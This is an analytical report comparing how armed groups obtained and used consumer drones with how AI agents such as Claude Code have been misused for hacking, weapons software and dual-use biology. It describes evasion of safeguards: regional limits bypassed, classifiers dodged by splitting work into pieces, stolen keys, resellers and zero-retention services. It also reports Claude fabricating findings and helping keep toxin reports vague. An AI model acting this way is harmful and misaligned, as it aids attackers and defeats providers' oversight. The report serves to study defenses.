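Investigators can also use a captured drone's serial number to trace the companies that sold it. By 2018, they had traced nine Islamic State drones to seven retailers in or run from Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. None of the seven had sold to Sujan. Rassler suggests that the group may have changed suppliers over time or run several buying networks at once. Having several networks would help explain why the 2015 arrests had so little effect.

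Investigators could rarely use a drone's serial number to identify its buyer. Conflict Armament Research documented 28 quadcopters that Iraqi forces had recovered by September 2019, and traced seven of them to distributors in five countries. A distributor in Singapore had sold one of the seven to a company in Dubai in August 2016, as part of a batch of 150. The company said it sold its drones one at a time, for cash, in a small electronics shop, and kept no record of customers or serial numbers at the time, so the drone could not be traced further. The United Arab Emirates began requiring owners to register their drones in May 2017.

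Better records could close that gap. Rassler proposed marking drones and their packaging so that investigators could more quickly trace a captured drone to the shop that sold it, and using software to flag suspicious orders, as banks do to detect money laundering. Dass wants sellers or authorities to keep records that identify users. Either proposal would put some burden on every ordinary customer, though probably less than a ban would.

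Drones built from parts are harder to trace. In an analysis for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, Ginn points out that the international system for tracing guns relies on the receiver, the core part that carries the serial number and stays with the gun for decades. A drone has no such part, because its owner can replace the frame, flight controller, radio and software separately. Ginn proposes combining serial numbers with digital identifiers and records of firmware, operators and purchases, and making it an offence to remove or alter an identifier.

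This could work fairly well for finished drones. A home-built FPV drone would require records on many small parts, and some manufacturers don't put serial numbers on theirs. Users can also destroy the numbers. Armament Research Services' *Emirati One-way Attack (OWA) Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs) in Iran & Sudan* quotes a person who inspected an attack drone in Sudan and found that the serial numbers had apparently been scratched off its components. That was a military model, but the same could be done to a consumer drone.

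Tracing begins only after a group has used a drone, so it can help prevent further harm by finding sellers the group will return to. The Islamic State did return to some retailers over long periods, so warning or watching those retailers might have kept some drones out of its hands. Conflict Armament Research's *Faster, Higher, Further* argues for sustained monitoring in the field and more supply-chain investigations. The organisation has an interest in recommending this work because it does the work itself, but the case for tracing repeat suppliers is still reasonable.

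Bulk purchases were easier to spot. When Conflict Armament Research asked a chemical distributor in Istanbul about an industrial material found in the group's explosives workshops, the distributor picked out one odd order from its sales list, six tonnes bought by the mobile phone business in Şanlıurfa. Unlike the manufacturer, the distributor could see that this customer sold phones. It has since begun recording which batch each customer buys.

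### Are explosives the real bottleneck?

In most countries, munitions are much harder to get than drones. If that is what limits attacks, armed drones should be common where munitions are plentiful and rare where governments tightly regulate munitions.

Organised armed groups have carried out far more drone attacks than lone attackers in countries with tight controls, who have managed very few. The Islamic State had captured military stores and ran its own weapons factories. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, attributes the rapid spread of armed drones in Myanmar partly to improvised production and shared knowledge. Small Wars Journal puts the 221 known cartel attacks at roughly 13% of all drone attacks by organisations that the United States designates as terrorist, which implies about 1,700 attacks in total.

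Some attempts to kill political leaders also fit this pattern. Paterson and Khalil describe two attacks in which the drones took off. In 2018, people linked to military defectors tried and failed to kill Venezuela's president. In 2021, Iraqi insurgents sent drones carrying explosives to the prime minister's home. Soldiers and insurgents have much better access to munitions than a student or a shop worker.

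However, places with plentiful munitions usually also have armed organisations, weak policing and a war in progress. Any of these could lead to drone attacks, so the comparison cannot separate their effects from the effect of available munitions.

Drone misuse that doesn't require explosives is a better test. If explosives are the bottleneck, this kind of misuse should be common even in well-policed countries, and the evidence suggests it is. Paterson and Khalil report that authorities recorded some 350 drone intrusions at 100 American military installations in 2024 and could not identify the operators. The *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024), by the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism and Conflict Armament Research, draws on consultations with governments, including a survey that 21 states answered. Surveillance was the most commonly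 reported use, and few states reported actual weaponisation. Many of the people behind these flights may be careless hobbyists who don't want to hurt anyone, so this is only moderate evidence. But it does show that buying a drone and flying it somewhere forbidden aren't the hard parts of an attack.

A lack of explosives cannot be the whole reason individual bombing plots fail, since some plotters apparently obtained or made them. The suspects in Queensland already had explosives and an armed drone. According to Dass, the man who planned to attack the power station in Nashville was preparing to fly a drone fitted with explosives when police arrested him. Jason Muzzicato made his own bombs.

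Controls on explosives may also have helped by giving the police more time and more chances to notice a plot, because a plotter who cannot buy a bomb has to experiment, order unusual materials or ask other people for help. This seems plausible for many of the failed plots, but confirming it would require knowing what first alerted the police in each case.

An organisation can also help a lone attacker past the bottleneck. In 2017 Australian police arrested two brothers over a plot to bomb a passenger jet. An Islamic State contact in Syria had sent them military-grade explosives by air freight. Rassler cites the case as evidence that the group could send both materials and technical advice abroad. Disrupting such a group may therefore protect countries far from its territory.

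Tighter rules did less against the Islamic State. Conflict Armament Research found that the group relied on supplies from outside its territory until at least 2016, including fertiliser for making explosives. In April 2015 journalists photographed porters carrying sacks of it across the Turkish border. Turkey closed the crossing to fertiliser, which held up a 125-tonne delivery, according to an apparent internal Islamic State report. Turkey began requiring more checks on buyers that October, and suspended domestic sales of the most easily misused kind in June 2016. The drone campaign still peaked in spring 2017. A shortage of bulk ingredients probably hurt the makers of car bombs more than the drone crews, because a small quadcopter carries so little that a modest stock of grenades can supply many flights.

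### Jamming, interception and nets

When the Islamic State flew large numbers of drones over Mosul in early 2017, American and Iraqi forces could only shoot at them with small arms, according to General Thomas. The Pentagon then launched a $700 million crash programme to find better defences. Files from Mosul suggested that the group was spending thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment. Even at $10,000 a month, it would have spent $120,000 a year, less than a five-thousandth of the Pentagon programme's $700 million.

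This comparison makes defence look worse than it was. The American money also paid for technology to use against other opponents, such as Iran and Hezbollah, and the files may have covered only part of the group's spending. An imbalance remains, though, because the attacker chooses where to strike and the defender has to prepare in many places. Rassler notes that counter-drone systems work only where someone has put them, and that hand-held ones depend on the operator seeing the drone in time.

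Jamming interferes with the radio signals between pilot and drone, or with satellite navigation. Jajcay's team found that it can be very effective, but fibre-optic drones have no radio link to jam. DroneSec's *Global Drone Threat Report 2026* (2026) lists increased use of these drones among the main developments of 2025. Drones that guide themselves to the target don't need a radio link to a pilot either.

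These ways of getting around jamming cost money, so jamming still has some effect. At the early-2026 price of $30 per kilometre, ten kilometres of cable cost about $300, almost as much as one of Ukraine's cheaper FPV drones. An army can afford that. Besides the expense, a small group may have trouble finding the cable and learning to fly with it, though it would need the cable only if its targets had jammers.

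Most civilian targets have no systems to detect or intercept drones. Paterson and Khalil write that each system covers only a small area and needs constant monitoring, and that no single type catches every kind of drone. Radar can miss small drones, and radio detectors can be unreliable against modified or home-built ones. Even a well-equipped army can fail to stop them. Hamas used more than 100 modified commercial drones in its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, and the damage some of them did to surveillance equipment delayed the Israeli response.

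Police also face legal limits and safety problems that soldiers in a war zone mostly don't. Australia forbids jammers except under narrow exemptions, and a drone brought down over a crowd may injure the people below. Some governments are loosening the rules. Britain expanded police powers in 2021, and in December 2025 the United States gave state and local police new authority to protect certain sites from drones. These laws should help at airports, stadiums and power stations, but police cannot put equipment at every street market.

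Physical barriers are the simplest defence. Troops in Ukraine hang nets over roads and fit metal cages to vehicles. A net works the same way whether a radio, a cable or onboard software guides the drone, so changing the control system doesn't help the attacker get past it. Nets need repairs and protect only what is underneath them.

### How much was restraint?

The controls may deserve less credit than this suggests for the lack of drone bombings in peaceful countries. People who want to kill a crowd can already do it with a gun or a vehicle, and very few try. Those few have little reason to spend months on a drone and a bomb.

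The death tolls support this objection. An Islamic State attack on a bakery in Dhaka in July 2016 killed 24 people, while military officials estimated that the group's whole drone-bombing campaign had killed more than a dozen. Most recorded cartel drone incidents in Mexico killed nobody. Consumer drones can injure and frighten many people, but they have been a poor way to kill large numbers at once.

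The choices of people who had access to drones support the same conclusion. The Christchurch attacker and the Michigan guardsman both used drones to study their targets but chose guns for the attack. Sujan and Sobuj knew how to buy drone parts, but the man they paid to carry out an attack in the United States didn't acquire any, according to Rassler.

Restraint and the appeal of simpler weapons probably explain why so few individuals attempted a drone bombing. Policing and the difficulty of getting explosives better explain why most of the known attempts failed, since those people had already decided to try. The same obstacles may also have deterred others who expected to fail or be caught.

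The objection is weaker for targets behind guards or fences. A drone can fly over them to reach a president or the equipment inside a power station, which a gunman would struggle to do. Its operator can also stay at a distance, which may appeal to people who would not risk their lives in a shooting. Several of the known plots were aimed at guarded or fenced targets.

Intent can also change faster than technology or law. In 2024 the Islamic State released posters urging drone attacks on the Paris Olympics. Dass argues that even a drone attack that did little physical damage could cause widespread panic, because drones get so much media attention. A terrorist who wanted publicity more than deaths might therefore choose a drone even when a simpler weapon would kill more people.

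## How are AI agents misused so far, and by whom?

Most of the well-documented misuse of AI agents is hacking, and most of the detailed cases come from Anthropic, which investigates and bans people who misuse its Claude models. By the summer of 2026, the company had caught spies, criminals, students and at least one person working alone. The evidence is fairly good that agents let these people work faster and attack more targets, but it is less clear how often agents let them do something they couldn't have done before.

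### The campaign disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to break into computer systems. Anthropic attributes the group to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

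The operators picked a target, and Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Several instances of the model ran at once, each with a small job such as looking for weaknesses, testing stolen passwords or sorting stolen data, while the harness kept track of the results. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People also made the final decisions about which data to take.

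Most of the hacking tools were free security programs that anyone can download. The group built the software that connected those tools to the model. Claude slowed the operators down because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but those models are now more than a year old.

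### How quickly did the method spread?

In September 2026 Anthropic published a much longer account, covering operations it had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that the method from the Chinese campaign had spread to "every class of actors we investigated". Its hacking cases include:

- A Russian-speaking operator, whom Anthropic links to the state-backed group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software recognised the operator's malware, agents rewrote it automatically.
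- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work.
- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. Its agents also searched network equipment for unknown flaws, and one such search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.
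- One French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics in the spring of 2026 and got inside at least 14 of them.

Anthropic detected the activist's campaign roughly six to eight months after it detected the Chinese group's, and about four to six months after the public learned of the Chinese campaign. All the other cases fall within a year of that first detection. These dates are when Anthropic found or stopped the activity, so the real gaps could be shorter or longer. The later users may not have copied the Chinese group. Anthropic found no connection between the cases, and some of the hackers used free attack frameworks that do much the same job as the group's custom software.

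It is unclear whether states or criminals misused AI agents first. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and then demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic identified this case in June 2025, about three months before the Chinese campaign. The criminal directed the work much more closely than the state-linked group did, so that group may have been first only in running a more autonomous attack. State hackers may also have run earlier operations that nobody has disclosed.

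Armed consumer drones spread from an armed group to armies, and lone attackers have achieved very little with them. Agent misuse has followed a different order, with one activist running a damaging campaign within a year of the first known state-linked one. A likely reason is that most lone drone attackers lack explosives, and hacking requires no equivalent. The activist needed a computer and access to Claude, which they got through stolen API keys (codes that let software use a paid service).

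Agents also seem to have spread about as fast as drones did in the fastest cases, such as the Islamic State, which went from its first known drone attack to regular use in six months. However, the drone timings come from known attacks, while the agent timings come from one company's detections.

A small team can still be skilled. One of the Chinese students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. Anthropic's 2025 report has better examples of people with little skill. Some used Claude to develop ransomware, and North Korean workers who got remote programming jobs by fraud seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without it. Overall, the cases are stronger evidence that a few capable people can now do the work of a large team than that beginners can do the work of experts.

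The recorded misuse also goes beyond hacking. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, a consultant in Bamako used Claude to build a system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Anthropic believes the consultant was working with Mali's state intelligence service. In another case, a French advertising company used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but few real people seem to have engaged with them.

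### The study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases cannot show whether misuse is becoming more serious overall. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tried to measure this in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, using 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques.

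They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 based on three things: how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how much damage the user did or could have done. They added the three parts rather than multiplying them so that someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would still get a substantial score. A high score therefore marks a worrying case, whether or not an attack succeeded.

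The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from about 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The average score over the whole year was 46.8.

Most users wanted help preparing attacks, and about 69% used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware. Only 54 of the 832 users (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a network they had already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, and lateral movement was the best sign of a high-risk user among the techniques. Technical skill was a poor indicator of risk and correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28).

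Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. If Anthropic became better at catching serious hackers, they would make up a larger share of its bans even if their behaviour had not changed. The researchers also point out that users asked more often for help with searching for accounts inside a victim's network (up 8.9%) and automated data theft (up 6.2%), and less often for help with tool development (down 12%). This fits a real shift towards live attacks, but the changes are modest, and better detection of live attacks could have produced them too.

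How the researchers chose the sample may also affect the scores. An account with a detailed record of activity has probably done more than one that Anthropic banned after a few requests, so the average banned hacker may score lower than 46.8. The researchers also write that the number of people using AI for hacking is growing. That is probably true, but a change in the shares of a selected sample can't establish it.

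### A Russian team's software for attack drones

One of Anthropic's September 2026 cases involves a small team in Russia that began using Claude Code in mid-May 2026 to write software for a swarm of FPV attack drones that would need no pilots. Anthropic thinks the members were freelancers outside the Russian state who did both civilian and military work. They had ties to a regional university and claimed to have funding from the defence ministry and other sources, but Anthropic could not verify the funding.

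The team wanted drones that could coordinate with one another, recognise targets, including people, through their cameras, and decide when to detonate without a person approving the attack. The team trained its recognition software on footage of fighting in Ukraine, sorted targets into "enemy" and "friendly", and used a point in the Donetsk region for its demonstration strikes.

The project got as far as simulations and tests on real circuit boards. Anthropic does not describe a flight by the finished system or any use in combat.

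Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, banned accounts associated with it, and used what it had learned to improve its safeguards. Eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work, which would have given Anthropic no reason for suspicion. The bans could not take back the code Claude Code had already written, because it had been saving that code directly into the team's own files.

Working software of this kind could replace much of an FPV pilot's skill. But an armed group might need engineers to use it, since Anthropic notes that the people in all four of its weapons-software cases already had expertise in the hardware. In one of the other cases, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude what had gone wrong.

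The Russian-speaking spy also copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. Stealing a design is another way around export controls, because the thief doesn't need a seller or a shipment.

### How much difference did the AI make?

Uplift is how much more a misuser achieves with AI than without it. Anthropic's investigators estimate it by comparing what someone did with what they think the same work would have taken before AI. They may well be right that some of these campaigns would have needed a team of hackers, but nobody can check by rerunning the attacks without Claude.

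*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to complete tasks that together model how a scientist would make a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen requests and answers for prohibited content. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

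AI may still have helped by a useful amount. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which spans a moderate disadvantage to more than a doubling. The people with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells and equipment.

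Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial ended in August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Anthropic says it can no longer be sure its current models would give no meaningful help with dangerous biological research.

The trial also tested laboratory work that an agent could not do for the participants, who had to handle the cells themselves. An agent helping a hacker can run the commands itself, so AI could make a large difference to someone breaking into a company's network even if it makes little difference to a beginner in a laboratory.

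### Did AI help steal $6.3 billion from Binance?

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Binance's own investigation. In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer, and after several interviews they sent him a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more developers' systems.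 They carried out the theft nine days later.

People disagree about AI's role in the Binance hack. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, found no evidence that AI agents had carried out the attack, but thought its speed suggested that the hackers were at least using AI to improve their methods. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, disagreed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He said the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's, and that the other steps were familiar and didn't require a model.

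Segal's account fits the published timeline best. Speed is weak evidence of AI, because an ordinary script can make thousands of transfers quickly. Zhao may be right about hacking in general, but he has a reason to blame new technology for a failure at the company he founded. Segal has an interest too, since his company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity on video calls.

If the internal tool was an agent, the hackers hijacked it instead of deploying their own, so they would not have needed an account with any AI company for that step. Binance's published findings don't establish how much the tool did or whether the hackers could have managed without it.

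### What the record leaves out

Most of this evidence comes from AI companies investigating their own users. Anthropic can see what people do with Claude, but not what they do with other companies' models or with open-weight models on their own computers. It also misses any Claude users who avoid detection. Total misuse therefore almost certainly exceeds the published cases.

The published cases are also more dramatic than most. Anthropic says they "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. It has reasons to publish cases that show its models are capable and its investigators catch people, and to withhold cases that would embarrass it. Outsiders can't see the users' conversations with Claude, so they mostly can't check the details, including the estimate of how much of the Chinese campaign the AI carried out.

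By October 2025, OpenAI had also found users who appeared to be criminals or spies, which supports part of Anthropic's account. It published two case studies titled *Cyber Operation* (2025), one on accounts that appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups and the other on accounts whose activity fitted the interests of Chinese intelligence. Both sets of users wanted help with ordinary hacking work such as malware and phishing.

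OpenAI was more cautious about uplift. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that their members were using AI to speed up old methods, not to gain new offensive abilities. Anthropic's view a year later is closer to OpenAI's than its more alarming statements suggest. Anthropic says that none of the hacking operations in its September 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique, and that the main change was how much work a few people could do.

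OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also reports that the same people often use several companies' products. They may use different models at different stages of an operation, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts. One company may therefore see only harmless-looking fragments of an operation, and two companies may count the same operation separately.

Google can see some attacks from the victim's side because its threat researchers also draw on the work of Mandiant, its business that helps organisations respond to break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that hackers had begun using malware that calls on AI while it is running. In May 2026 the group reported the first case in which it believed a hacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The hacker was a criminal who planned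 to use the exploit on a large scale. Google did not think its Gemini model was involved, according to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, so Gemini's records alone would probably not have revealed the case.

Governments have published less about agents. The FBI's statement on Binance covered who stole the money, but not whether they used AI. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that in September 2026 three US agencies accused Chinese companies of systematic distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. Distillation is a different problem from criminals or spies using agents for attacks.

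Police and victims may also struggle to tell when an attacker has used an agent. Investigators who recover a drone with a grenade attached know what kind of weapon the attacker used and may be able to trace its serial number. But a login with a stolen password can look the same whether a person or an agent entered it.

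## Can companies that host AI models keep misusers out?

Companies that host AI models have kept some misusers away from their models' most dangerous capabilities, but have not kept determined people off their services. Their main advantage over a drone maker is that they are involved in every use, so they can refuse any request or stop serving a model entirely. DJI's restrictions took effect only when the owner installed an update, and the company had no comparable way to ground every drone of one model. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that Anthropic took two new models offline in June 2026, days after unveiling them, because a US government directive barred foreign nationals from using them.

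But banning users doesn't undo work they have already finished, as with the Russian team's drone software. Mali's phone surveillance system kept running on models inside the country after Anthropic banned the consultant who had built it.

### Five biology cases

Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 includes five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could also help someone make a biological weapon:

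- A platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models had a customer who wanted help with a grant application. It proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties, on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus at a military institute.
- A researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals.
- A customer of another reseller had Claude draft an entire grant application about the virus family that includes smallpox. It took about an hour.
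- A researcher built a collection of venom molecules and a system for optimising them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines.
- Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme, and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, so outsiders can't judge the work. The scientists had training and institutional backing, so their case is a demanding test of access controls but a poor guide to how a lone beginner would fare.

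### Sign-up checks and regional limits

Anthropic does not offer Claude in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. The users in all five biology cases got around its regional limits, often by making their traffic appear to come from the United States. These cases do not show how often the limits work, because a report on misuse would not include people who gave up at the sign-up page.

The regional limits also gave Anthropic grounds to ban the accounts doing the venom and toxin work, which it eventually did after its classifiers had let most of that work through. Showing that an account breaks a location rule is much easier than deciding whether a toxin is meant for a painkiller or a poison. But the rule treats a cancer researcher in Shanghai the same way as a weapons engineer.

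Identity checks are more selective. Anthropic can require users to prove who they are when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, and it bans accounts that fail. However, there is a large trade in false identities. Chinese AI companies trying to copy Claude's abilities through distillation used thousands of accounts opened with false names and stolen payment cards. One Russian-speaking criminal got past automated identity checks on exchange and marketplace websites, and took over sessions that real people had just verified.

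Someone with a stolen API key doesn't face a sign-up check, because the key belongs to an existing customer. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys, and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks. Requests made with a stolen key look like the customer's own, so the provider can detect the thief only by noticing unusual behaviour.

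### What classifiers stop

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that send flagged requests from Fable 5, then the company's strongest generally available model, to the less capable Opus 5. At launch, the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions, including some from people trying to understand their own lab results. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the range of questions they blocked, which reduced these switches to Opus 5 by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 still wouldn't help with virology, toxicology or molecular design.

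The bird flu case is the best evidence that classifiers can limit harm even when a misuser has an account. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Classifiers on Anthropic's better models blocked this kind of work, so all of it took place on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the two models' limited abilities make it believable.

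The chikungunya case is more mixed. The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the original grant request, which led Anthropic to investigate. But the research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of the results, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function.

In the remaining three cases, the classifiers worked as designed and still let the research through. The smallpox-family application proposed to weaken a virus by removing a gene, and Claude helped because this looked like legitimate research. The same knowledge could help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus. The researchers on the venom and toxin projects were studying new compounds, while Anthropic says it designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential.

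Fable 5's broader restrictions would probably have caught much of this work, but they would have sent it to Opus 5, the model that drafted the smallpox-family application. Opus 5 has its own classifiers for the most dangerous requests. For ambiguous ones, the user still gets Opus 5's help and loses only Fable 5's extra ability.

Classifiers are also less reliable when a user divides a harmful project into ordinary-looking pieces. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards were less consistent when he spread the work over smaller sessions.

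### Monitoring, bans and missing records

Monitoring can connect requests that look harmless on their own. Anthropic's investigators started with the blocked chikungunya request and uncovered the whole platform behind it. They also examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Investigators need records, however, and some business customers have zero data retention, so the provider does not store the content of their requests. The chikungunya platform used a zero-retention service to hide what its customers were asking. A classifier can still screen these requests, but investigators can't read them later.

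In May 2026 Anthropic banned every account it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the network that disguised the platform's location, and told other AI companies and governments. The operator returned within days. Within weeks he was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, and his customers were still reaching Claude through companies that had zero data retention.

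The ban made some extra work for the operator, and Anthropic learned more by watching what he did next. But the service stayed in business, even though Anthropic had acted against the accounts and the network behind them at the same time.

### Resellers and front companies

An AI reseller works much like the Hong Kong firms that bought drone parts for Hamed Dehghan. Each buys under an acceptable name for a customer the supplier would refuse. Unlike those firms, a reseller can hide many customers behind one account. More than a dozen unrelated customers used the account that produced the smallpox-family application, and they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

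Some resellers of AI access are also front companies in the ordinary sense. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, ran one through a shell company with no obvious link to it. In a case that involved both AI and the resale of physical goods, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong who could buy European-made goods for Russian customers.

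| What someone cut off | Replacement | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hong Kong firms linked to Dehghan | New Hong Kong firms | Less than a year |
| European suppliers of KB Navis, the Russian missile-parts maker | More purchases from China | Almost none |
| The chikungunya platform's access to Claude | Accounts under new identities | Days |
| Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent Claude accounts | A second pool | Short, but Anthropic gives no figure |

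Accounts seem quicker to replace than front companies, but by how much is uncertain because Dehghan probably needed much less than a year to replace one. The speed of replacement also seems to depend at least as much on having a backup ready as on the kind of product. KB Navis was already buying from China before the war, and Alibaba had its second pool of accounts before it lost the first.

The provider has one big advantage over the drone seller because it gets repeated chances to interrupt misuse. A misuser of a hosted model needs a working account for as long as the project lasts, whereas a front company buying drones only has to survive until they arrive. The drones will fly even if investigators expose the company the next day. The provider's advantage matters much only if finding accounts is easier than opening them. Anthropic tries to improve its odds by tracing suspicious accounts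 to one organisation and acting against them together.

Buyers in the grey market also risk being cheated. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and stole their Claude login details to sell to other resellers. A misuser without a trusted supplier may therefore pay for access and get neither Claude nor secrecy.

Models that Anthropic had not released were much harder to reach. A Russian-speaking criminal who had stolen API keys from an AI vendor attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. He tried more than a dozen ways to get a pre-release version of Claude, and all failed.

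### Who gets trusted access?

Anthropic concluded from the smallpox-family, venom and toxin cases that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. The company now thinks the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities is trusted access, in which it checks who users are and why they need the capabilities before granting them.

This helps because a provider can often check facts about an applicant more easily than the purpose of a request. For example, it can phone a drug company and ask whether someone works there. But the scientists in the five cases seem to have had real jobs, and some were working on state-supported research, so a basic employment check might have admitted them. A useful programme also has to assess the institution and monitor approved users in case they start doing something else.

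OpenAI started its programme for security work in February 2026, according to *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber* reports that by April the programme was expanding from a limited pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

By late 2026 the programme was called Daybreak and had two tiers. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, which makes some models less likely to refuse tasks such as analysing malware. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* describes an eligibility page that covers identity verification and hardware security keys, which protect an account even if someone steals the password. Daybreak Red is for approved organisations, and OpenAI requires it for reduced refusals on its newest general models. The specialised GPT-6 Cyber model requires another approval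 in addition to Daybreak Red.

Several of OpenAI's rules address the ways people gained access to Claude. Customers may not resell Daybreak access or share it with outsiders. An approved organisation must turn on reduced refusals for particular users or projects. Requests to GPT-6 Cyber through an API key must come from network addresses on an approved list, so a stolen key alone shouldn't be enough to use the model.

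OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to verify their identity and show that the research fits their institution's mission. Organisations must also have controls against misuse by their own staff and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a separate biology model, which the company offered first to qualified businesses in the United States and opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September. OpenAI also extended access in May to vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

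Anthropic's approach is similar. Its generally available models block most security work, and Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for qualifying professionals. A parallel programme covers the life sciences. Approved organisations can use Mythos 5.2. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes it as the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, but without Fable's safeguards for hacking and biology. Anthropic is therefore deciding who may use abilities that the public model already has.

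Both companies have published much more about how they admit users than about the results. None of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved Mythos, which is encouraging, but few people could use it for much of that period. About 40 organisations were getting an early version, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic also says that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. Approved customers are likely to attract more of these attempts as the programmes grow.

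### Privacy, exclusion and company power

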